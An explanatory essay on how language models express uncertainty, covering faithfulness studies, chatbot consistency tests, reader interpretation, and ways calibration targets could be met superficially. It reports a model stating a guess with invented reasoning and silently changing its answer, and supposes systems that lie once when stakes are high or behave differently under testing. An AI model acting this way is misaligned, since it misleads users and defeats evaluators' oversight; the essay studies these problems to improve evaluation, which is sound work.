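| "Certainly" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| "Probably" | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.7 | 0 |

The first model's wording is perfectly faithful but badly calibrated, while the second's is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers the model would have changed on another attempt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) draws the same distinction between what it calls faithful calibration and traditional calibration, which compares confidence with an external judgment of correctness.

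Users care about whether an answer is true, but the argument for targeting faithfulness is that a model can only report the uncertainty it has. It can't hedge selectively on mistakes that it makes consistently and can't detect. Faithfulness also connects an ECE to ordinary replies. If every claim's decisiveness equals the model's confidence in it, the wording has the same ECE as the confidence. Otherwise, a good ECE for the confidence doesn't guarantee a good one for the wording.

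### Do hedges follow the model's uncertainty?

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models from 2023 and 2024 on factual questions from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, which consists of queries from real users. Each model answered each question once, and a judge model, Gemini Ultra, scored how decisive the answer was. The researchers then sampled 20 more answers and took the model's confidence to be the share that didn't contradict the first one. On 100 examples, the judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

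A simple average of faithfulness would flatter models that are usually confident. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence. If its confidence averages 0.9, so does its faithfulness. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and count each bin equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges now scores about 0.5. These are the results for the largest model from each company:

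| Instruction | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Without special instructions, none of the five models hedged, even on questions where a model's own sampled answers contradicted one another. Asking for hedges raised some scores, but none in the study exceeded 0.70. Adding examples raised GPT-4's score on PopQA but lowered Gemini Ultra's to about its original level.

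Even the 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model can also raise its cMFG by hedging uninformatively. Suppose a model writes every answer so that readers give it a probability of 0.5. If the model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average difference between that confidence and the readers' estimate is 0.25, so the cMFG is 0.75, higher than any model scored. Wording that readers always take as 0.8 gets 0.66. A score above 0.5 can come from hedging more often, whether or not the hedges fall on the uncertain answers. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak correlation, which is clearer evidence than the score.

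The scores also exclude questions that a model declined to answer, which made up 1% of the total with the plain instruction and 10% with the instruction to hedge. Declining is one way to express uncertainty, so the scores don't cover everything a user would see.

*MetaFaith* (2025) extended the test to more models and prompts. It uses the same ten-bin score but adds a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which constant hedging can't improve. It found that models still largely failed to express their uncertainty faithfully and that ordinary prompts helped only slightly. Some methods designed to match confidence with accuracy made the wording less faithful, so improving calibration can reduce faithfulness.

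*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical cMFG of current leading models, nearly the same range Yona and colleagues found. If the figure comes from new measurements, cMFG has changed little in two years, even though models have improved.

Further training may do more than prompts. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on their own sampled answers after adding hedges that reflect how much the answers vary. They aimed to change how a model words its answers without changing how often it gives each one. They report that this works across several models and sets of questions, with both numerical and verbal hedges.

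Stated percentages can be just as uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

### A guess presented as an analysis

With reasoning models, an evaluator can also compare the doubts in the model's written thinking with the confidence in its reply. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure".

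Anthropic found these cases while reviewing the model's reinforcement-learning training. Tools based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase and searched the summaries for patterns. Various Claude models also read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model's final answer was more confident than its thinking could support. Most of these cases involved mathematics.

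In one episode, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its thinking, it guessed that the usual answer to this kind of puzzle was B and settled on B "without clearer net". In its reply, it said that the diagonals had to meet correctly at the shared edges and that only one option satisfied this, although it had never done that analysis. This goes further than leaving out a hedge, because a reader would take the invented reasoning as evidence for the answer.

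More rarely, the reply gave a different answer from the one in the thinking. When asked to score how likely some code was to compile, the model repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its thinking and then reported 0.82 without explanation.

Anthropic doesn't say how often either pattern occurred, so its finding can't be compared with a cMFG or used to estimate the risk for one reply. The episodes also come from reward-based training rather than conversations with customers. Still, people who tried the model before release complained of overconfident claims that it later retracted. Another Claude model reviewed a draft of the assessment and concluded that the draft understated internal measurements of this behavior. Anthropic revised the draft and says it plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

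Opus 5 gets nearly the maximum score on the system card's "Overconfidence" test, which measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. A model could pass this test every time and still present a guess about a cube as an analysis. On a separate test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 but also a 6% higher rate of wrong answers, because it declined fewer questions.

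### Answers that change from day to day

Users can't sample a chatbot 20 times to find out how much its answers vary, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact did something similar. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification. Full Fact's staff judged the answers on factual accuracy, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

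TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some answers changed when the facts had not. Several chatbots, asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2022 on some days and 2025, the year of the women's team's latest European title, on others. In mid-September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

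An exact figure can make an error hard to spot, because a reader would probably assume the chatbot had looked it up. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

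Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. If a chatbot says 2025 on six days out of ten and 2022 on the other four, a faithful reply would be something like "probably 2025". A person who asks once and gets a flat "2022" can't tell that the chatbot might give a different answer the next day.

These changes are weaker evidence about a model's confidence than 20 samples taken at once, because companies update their chatbots, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days. The 22 questions also aren't enough to estimate how often this happens in general. But a larger study by the Open Data Institute supports the point about tone. It used more than 22,000 prompts about British government services and found that the models rarely admitted not knowing an answer, according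 to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### What readers infer

Even if the wording conveyed the model's confidence faithfully, readers would still have to interpret it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and with whether the answers were correct.

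People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' own confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A longer explanation can therefore raise a reader's confidence while the model's confidence and hedges stay the same.

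In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, expressing more doubt where confidence was low. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that wording can convey a model's confidence to readers. But the researchers chose the wording, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would produce it on its own.

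Estimating a probability is different from acting on an answer, which Kim, Liao and colleagues tested more directly in 2024. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, and some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Much of the gain seems to have come from following fewer wrong answers, although people still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so hedges that look equivalent may not work equally well.

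Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people are likely to double-check a correct answer that sounds hesitant. The checking is worthwhile if hesitant answers are wrong more often than the rest, but it wastes effort if the model hedges at random.

Readers also vary substantially in how they interpret hedges, so averaging their interpretations into one number for each phrase is not ideal, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes. Suppose half of all readers take "probably" as 60% and half take it as 80%. The average is 70%, so an evaluator who uses it will find the word perfectly calibrated for answers that are right 70% of the time. But if checking an answer costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $4, it is worth checking any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Readers who take "probably" as 60% will check these answers, and those who take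 it as 80% won't. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses this by treating the confidence a phrase expresses as a spread of values instead of a single one.

### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

A more direct approach is to test what readers believe after reading, without analyzing the hedges. Band, Li and colleagues proposed this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), where they call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts let readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

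Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a scientist that includes "I estimate a 30% chance that she was born in Vienna." A reader then answers the question "Where was she born?" by assigning probabilities to the possible answers. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the truth, and the model receives the score as its reward. This reward favors paragraphs that express the model's uncertainty in words readers will interpret correctly.

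With this approach, nobody has to decide what number "probably" stands for. A long text can contain many claims with different degrees of doubt, and leaving out a doubt lowers the model's score if it matters to one of the questions. The proper scoring rule also favors informative texts, which a calibration score alone would not.

Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in this way. In automated and human evaluations, it was significantly better calibrated than models trained only to be more factual, with similar accuracy. The advantage also held on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, none of which it was trained on.

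The method relies on the reader used in training resembling the people who will read the text. Training needs far more forecasts than people could supply, so another language model is used as the reader. If this simulated reader interprets "probably" as 70% and people interpret it as 85%, the model being trained can learn to write "probably" before answers that are right 70% of the time. The simulated reader will then be perfectly calibrated, while human readers will be overconfident by 15 points. Explicit percentages reduce this risk because they leave less to interpret, but they also make the text less like normal writing.

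A model gets no reward for expressing doubt about a claim that no question covers, and different users will have different questions about the same paragraph. A user's own knowledge also affects the forecast. A pharmacist and a patient may infer different probabilities from the same sentence about a dose, so a text can be linguistically calibrated for one and not the other.

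## How a calibration target in deployment could be met superficially

Developers have little reason to manipulate a calibration score that nobody requires. That would change if a system in use needed, say, an ECE below 0.05 to satisfy a regulator or customer, or to qualify for a leaderboard. A developer could meet such a target by making the system's confidence more informative, but there are easier ways that leave users no better off.

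### Existing and proposed targets

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that certification bodies test AI systems for truthfulness. Certifiers would mainly look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. They could also check the calibration of systems that state probabilities. Only a clearly wrong probability counts as a negligent falsehood, so a system could be moderately overconfident about everything and still pass the main test. The paper doesn't specify how much calibration error would be acceptable.

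Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that major leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw comparable to leaving out basic training settings. They don't set a required score, and they mention no law, technical standard or purchasing rule that does. Their paper isn't a legal survey, so such a requirement may exist.

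Of the nine model reports in which no calibration results were found, six cover models with public weights: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Outside researchers can compute token probabilities for these models and measure calibration themselves. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, researchers depend on what the companies make available.

A developer may test how a model handles uncertainty without reporting a calibration score. Anthropic, for example, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, with no internet access, and marked each response as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, and it scored better when Anthropic weighed the two against each other. Developers may also use "calibration" more loosely, and a company could claim it in that sense without calculating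 an ECE. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

### Ways to improve the score alone

The table lists nine ways to meet a calibration target without giving users better information. The middle column shows how much each already happens, whatever the reason. None of the studies behind it describes a developer doing any of this to meet a target.

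| Method | Does it happen? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| State the overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer | Researchers have built such systems for comparison, and rescaling can come close to it | AUROC, or a comparison with the Brier score of a constant confidence |
| Fit a correction to the test's own kind of question | Ordinary practice | New questions drawn from actual use |
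| Change the mix of easy and hard questions | Test sets differ anyway; deliberate use is possible in principle | Separate results by difficulty, on questions chosen by someone else |
| Pick the best-looking bins, prompt or source of confidence | Possible in principle, and hard to rule out when reports omit these details | A method fixed before the test |
| Decline selected questions | A side effect of leaving declined or unreadable answers out of the score | The share of questions answered, and answers to the declined ones |
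| Add safe claims to long answers | Possible in principle | Errors per response, or fixed questions about each response |
| Score a number that users never see | Ordinary practice | A test of what readers believe |
| Save overconfidence for a few important falsehoods | Possible in principle | A targeted search for the worst cases |
| Certify one system and deploy another | Possible in principle | Audits of the deployed system |

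Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a system can lower its ECE by always stating its overall accuracy, but they ask only for "a calibration score" and consider AUROC less useful for deployment. A leaderboard that added only an ECE column would rank System A, which stated 70% confidence every time, equally with System B, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy in each subject. To check for this, an evaluator can compare a system's Brier score with ā(1 − ā), the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy ā.

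Fitting a correction to the test answers makes the score meaningless. Isotonic regression then always gives an ECE of 0, because it replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed on those answers. Developers normally fit the correction on separate questions from the same collection, which is legitimate but gives little evidence of calibration on questions from outside it. The ECE of Damani and colleagues' model, for example, was much higher outside the collection it trained on.

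Questions drawn from real use may not be representative of it. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested that model for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. Flagged conversations probably contain more errors than ordinary ones, so a calibration score computed on them could be worse than the score for everyday use.

A developer who can choose the method after seeing the results can pick from many scores. Four sources of confidence, three prompts and three sets of bins make 36 combinations. If the scores varied independently around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest would be about 0.06 on average. In practice the scores would vary together because they would be calculated from many of the same answers, but the methods would also have real differences, as they did when GPT-4o checked factual claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that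 researchers rarely justify their choice of bins, so a reader often can't tell whether a developer fixed the method in advance.

A company could meet a calibration target without manipulating anything, by reporting the calibration of a number its users never see. It could publish an excellent ECE for token probabilities while its chatbot states every answer without qualification. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every evaluation to specify which kind of confidence it tests, and researchers to evaluate verbalized confidence in its own right. That would help with stated percentages, but for ordinary replies an evaluator would still have to find out what readers conclude from the wording, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

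### Declining to answer

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in all its answers and is right on 90% of 500 history questions and 50% of 500 dosage questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If it declines every dosage question and the evaluator scores only the history answers, its ECE is 0.

Withholding these answers may be a real improvement, since a pharmacist is better off with no answer than with a confident one that is wrong half the time. But the model has also withheld 250 correct answers, which the ECE doesn't show. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes an extreme case, a program that answers only what it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make a mistake, and if it stated 100% confidence in every answer it gave, it would be perfectly calibrated. Kate Soule, who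 works on IBM's language models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that says "I don't know" to every question isn't very useful.

Declining at random doesn't usually change the ECE much, but it can greatly improve other measures. One published hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports that GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on this measure and an accuracy of 57%. Out of 100 questions, that is about 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 declined. If the model declined a random half of the questions it now answers, it would give about 28.5 right answers and 18.5 wrong ones. The hallucination rate would fall to 18.5 / 71.5, or 26%, although the model would be no better at recognizing its mistakes. Accuracy would also fall by half, which anyone who looked at both figures would notice.

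To detect a system that meets the target superficially by declining questions, evaluators can report the share of questions answered alongside the ECE. They can also plot how accuracy changes as a system declines more of the questions it is least confident about. System B's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% when it declines the half it is least confident about. System A has the same confidence in every answer, so it can only decline at random, and its accuracy stays at about 70%. Evaluators can also require answers to the declined questions. If the system gets most of them right, it declined too often.

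The evaluator can have the same effect on the score without changing the model by leaving out hedged or unreadable answers, as Michael and colleagues did. Such exclusions have ordinary technical reasons, but a developer who had to meet a calibration target would have a motive to make unfavorable answers unreadable.

### Adding safe claims

Developers can also dilute the falsehoods in a long answer by making their systems add many obviously true claims. Evans and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to do this if evaluators divide the number of falsehoods by the number of claims. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for improving it.

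The same applies to calibration. Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten claims, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. It then adds 20 claims that nobody would dispute, such as "Vienna is in Austria", each with 100% confidence:

| | Claims | Wrong claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 10 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| With 20 safe claims added | 30 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

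All three scores improve a great deal, although the ten claims a reader might want to know about are unchanged. This makes padding harder to detect than stating the base rate. The Brier score and AUROC both distinguish System B from System A, but padding improves them along with the ECE, because the model can separate trivial claims from difficult ones.

Evans and colleagues suggest combining several metrics, such as falsehoods per claim, per question and per conversation. Padding the biography doesn't change the number of falsehoods per response, which stays at four. Another solution is to decide before the test what a reader would want to know, as Band and colleagues did by asking readers fixed questions after they had read a text. Padding such as "Vienna is in Austria" doesn't help anyone forecast where the scientist was born.

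Padding can also happen by accident if a model learns to write longer answers. According to karozieminski, OpenAI's system card shows that GPT-5.5's individual factual claims are right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's. A user who reads a whole response also needs to know how many claims it contains. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right have a 40% chance of including at least one error. With 20 independent claims at 97%, the chance is 46%.

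### A few important falsehoods

A calibrated system could also mislead people on purpose, or because its training rewarded it for doing so. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues observe that a system could strategically choose a single statement and overstate its probability with only a small effect on its average calibration score. They compare this to a person who earns trust by being extremely truthful and accurate, but lies once when the stakes are high.

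Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and states 99% confidence in one claim when it should have stated 1%. This changes the ECE by at most 0.0001 and the Brier score by about the same amount, because both are averages over all the answers. If the claim is that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, the harm could outweigh the benefit of many well-calibrated answers.

Evaluators would have to search for such cases directly. Evans and colleagues propose looking for the inputs that produce the most severe falsehoods, with help from automated search and tools for inspecting a model's internals. They doubt that any system could avoid every negligent falsehood under such a search, so they suggest the weaker requirement that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. An evaluator could ask follow-up questions after each false answer and check whether the system corrects itself when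 shown contradictory evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise a related problem for AI agents, which can take very unlikely actions that standard calibration metrics won't detect.

Even a thorough test covers only the system the developer submits. Evans and colleagues say they know of no general way for a user to verify what software is running on a company's computers unless some part of the hardware or software is already trusted. They suggest occasional audits, with loss of certification as the penalty for deploying a different system. A system might also behave differently with automated testers than with people, in which case an audit would have to include real conversations.

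### Penalties for confident errors

Evaluators could change how existing tests are graded instead of adding a calibration score to them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower grade than a fair answer containing false information.

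They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

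Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a developer who doesn't know the penalty must guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best for every penalty. They call this "behavioral calibration", and evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

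To see what this adds to an ECE, suppose Systems A, B and C follow the instruction using the confidence they stated earlier. System C gave the same answers as B, with confidence 7 points too high on both subjects. These are their total scores on the 1,000 questions:

| Threshold | Penalty | A (0.70 on everything) | B (0.90 and 0.50) | C (0.97 and 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
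| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0 | −500 |

At a threshold of 0.75, System A declines everything, while B and C answer the history questions, so stating the base rate no longer earns a top score. At 0.95, C still answers the history questions and loses 500 points because it is overconfident. But at 0.50 all three systems get the same score, so an evaluator who used only that threshold could not tell them apart. A developer who knew which threshold to expect would need to calibrate the model only around that point.

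A model could also follow the threshold on tests and still bluff in ordinary use, where users don't state one. The models Yona and colleagues tested didn't hedge when asked a plain question, and some hedged more when told to. An evaluator could check for this by giving the model the same questions without the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and has no category for hedged answers. A long response counts as wrong if it contains a single falsehood, so padding it with true statements doesn't help, but a biography with one wrong date scores the same as one that is mostly invented. In several of the benchmarks they examined, a language model grades the answers and may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

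### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a medical benchmark from Ashoka University in India, already uses similar penalties. It tests whether AI systems can diagnose patients from medical images and recognize when to leave a case to a human. In July 2026 it covered 200 cases and 16 models. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0.

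Human radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a separate index that combines the reliability of a model's own diagnoses, the share of cases it handles itself, and how well it hands over uncertain ones. Many open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The researchers say that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often, and a ranking by accuracy alone would not have shown this.

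The main score may still encourage exaggeration. Suppose that a correct diagnosis at a given confidence level earns g points and a wrong one loses g, with larger values of g at higher levels. The Decoder describes this symmetry only for high confidence. If it holds at every level, a diagnosis with probability p of being right has an expected score of

pg − (1 − p)g = g(2p − 1).

Whenever p is above 0.5, the expected score rises with g, so the best choice is the highest confidence level. If the maximum is 10 points per case, a diagnosis that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 2 at the highest confidence level and 1 at a level worth 5 points. A model that honestly chose the middle level would score lower on average than one that claimed certainty.

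Larger losses for wrong answers at the top confidence level would correct this. If a right answer gained 4 points at the middle level and 10 at the top, and a wrong answer lost 4 at the middle level and 28 at the top, the top level would have the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 80%. The diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.8 at the middle level and −5.2 at the top.

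Models that behave differently can also get similar totals. A model that diagnosed all 200 cases with top confidence and got 138 right would score 760, about the same as the best model. A model that diagnosed only 100 cases with top confidence, got 88 right and declined the rest would also score 760. A hospital might strongly prefer one to the other, but it would need to know their accuracy and how many cases they declined to tell them apart. The total also varies by chance. Its standard error for the model that answers everything is about 130 points, so the test can't reliably rank such models when they are 50 points apart.

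The choice of cases may limit how far the results apply to everyday work. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) calls the first version of the benchmark "spectrum biased" and describes its cases as complex. If this is also true of the second version, models may be less overconfident on routine scans, or even underconfident, as Michael and colleagues found on easy questions. A different model led each of the three rankings, so a developer could advertise the ranking on which its own model did best.

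### The case for publishing a score anyway

Defenders of aggregate scores can accept all of this and still want a published figure, because large errors are hard to hide. If a system's average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 70%, its ECE is at least 0.25 however the bins are chosen, because splitting a bin never lowers the score. The developer could get below that only by changing the answers, the confidences or the questions.

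Stating the base rate is also better for users than severe overconfidence. Suppose checking an answer costs a company $1 and a wrong answer costs it $10. If the system states 95% confidence in every answer and the company believes it, the company expects to lose $0.50 on each unchecked answer, so it checks none of its 1,000 answers. If only 70% are right, it loses $3,000. If the system states 70% instead, the company checks every answer and pays $1,000. The system still can't show which answers are wrong, but its users know they need to check.

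Several of the easier methods also stop working when evaluators use questions the developer hasn't seen. A system that always states 70% will have an ECE of 0.15 on a new set where its accuracy is 55%. A correction fitted to the old questions may fail in the same way. Separate results for each subject, or a proper score, would expose System A. These checks require no new mathematics, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most current benchmarks already supply the confidence and the correctness judgment needed to calculate a calibration score.

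The main difficulty is getting enough reliable labels. An evaluator needs about 340 labelled answers at 70% confidence to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, which is just enough to detect a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Testing 20 subjects at five confidence levels each would take about 34,000 labelled answers. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, that would be about 5,700 hours of work, or roughly three years for one person. Evans and colleagues estimate that detecting a falsehood that occurs once in 1,000 inputs also takes at least thousands of inputs, and conclude that evaluators would have to automate at least part of the work. An automated grader would reduce the expert time needed, but its mistakes would affect the calibration score.

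Once a test is public, developers can also fit their systems to it, which makes its labels less useful. The next round of testing therefore needs new questions and labels.

No evaluator could afford to test every group, because just twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question concerns a child or contains a number, define more than a million combinations. Multicalibration covers only the groups someone has specified, and a developer who knew the list could correct the system for those groups and neglect the rest. An evaluator could make this harder by choosing the groups after the developer has submitted the system, prioritizing those where errors do the most harm. Haghtalab and colleagues used a similar idea when they scored forecasters on randomly selected days.

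Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also check each system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent. These conversations come from real use, so the developer can't choose an easier mix of questions. With 300 labelled answers at 70% confidence, the standard error is under 3 points, so an overall error of 20 points would be obvious. But if those answers were split among 100 groups, each group would have only three, too few to measure its calibration.
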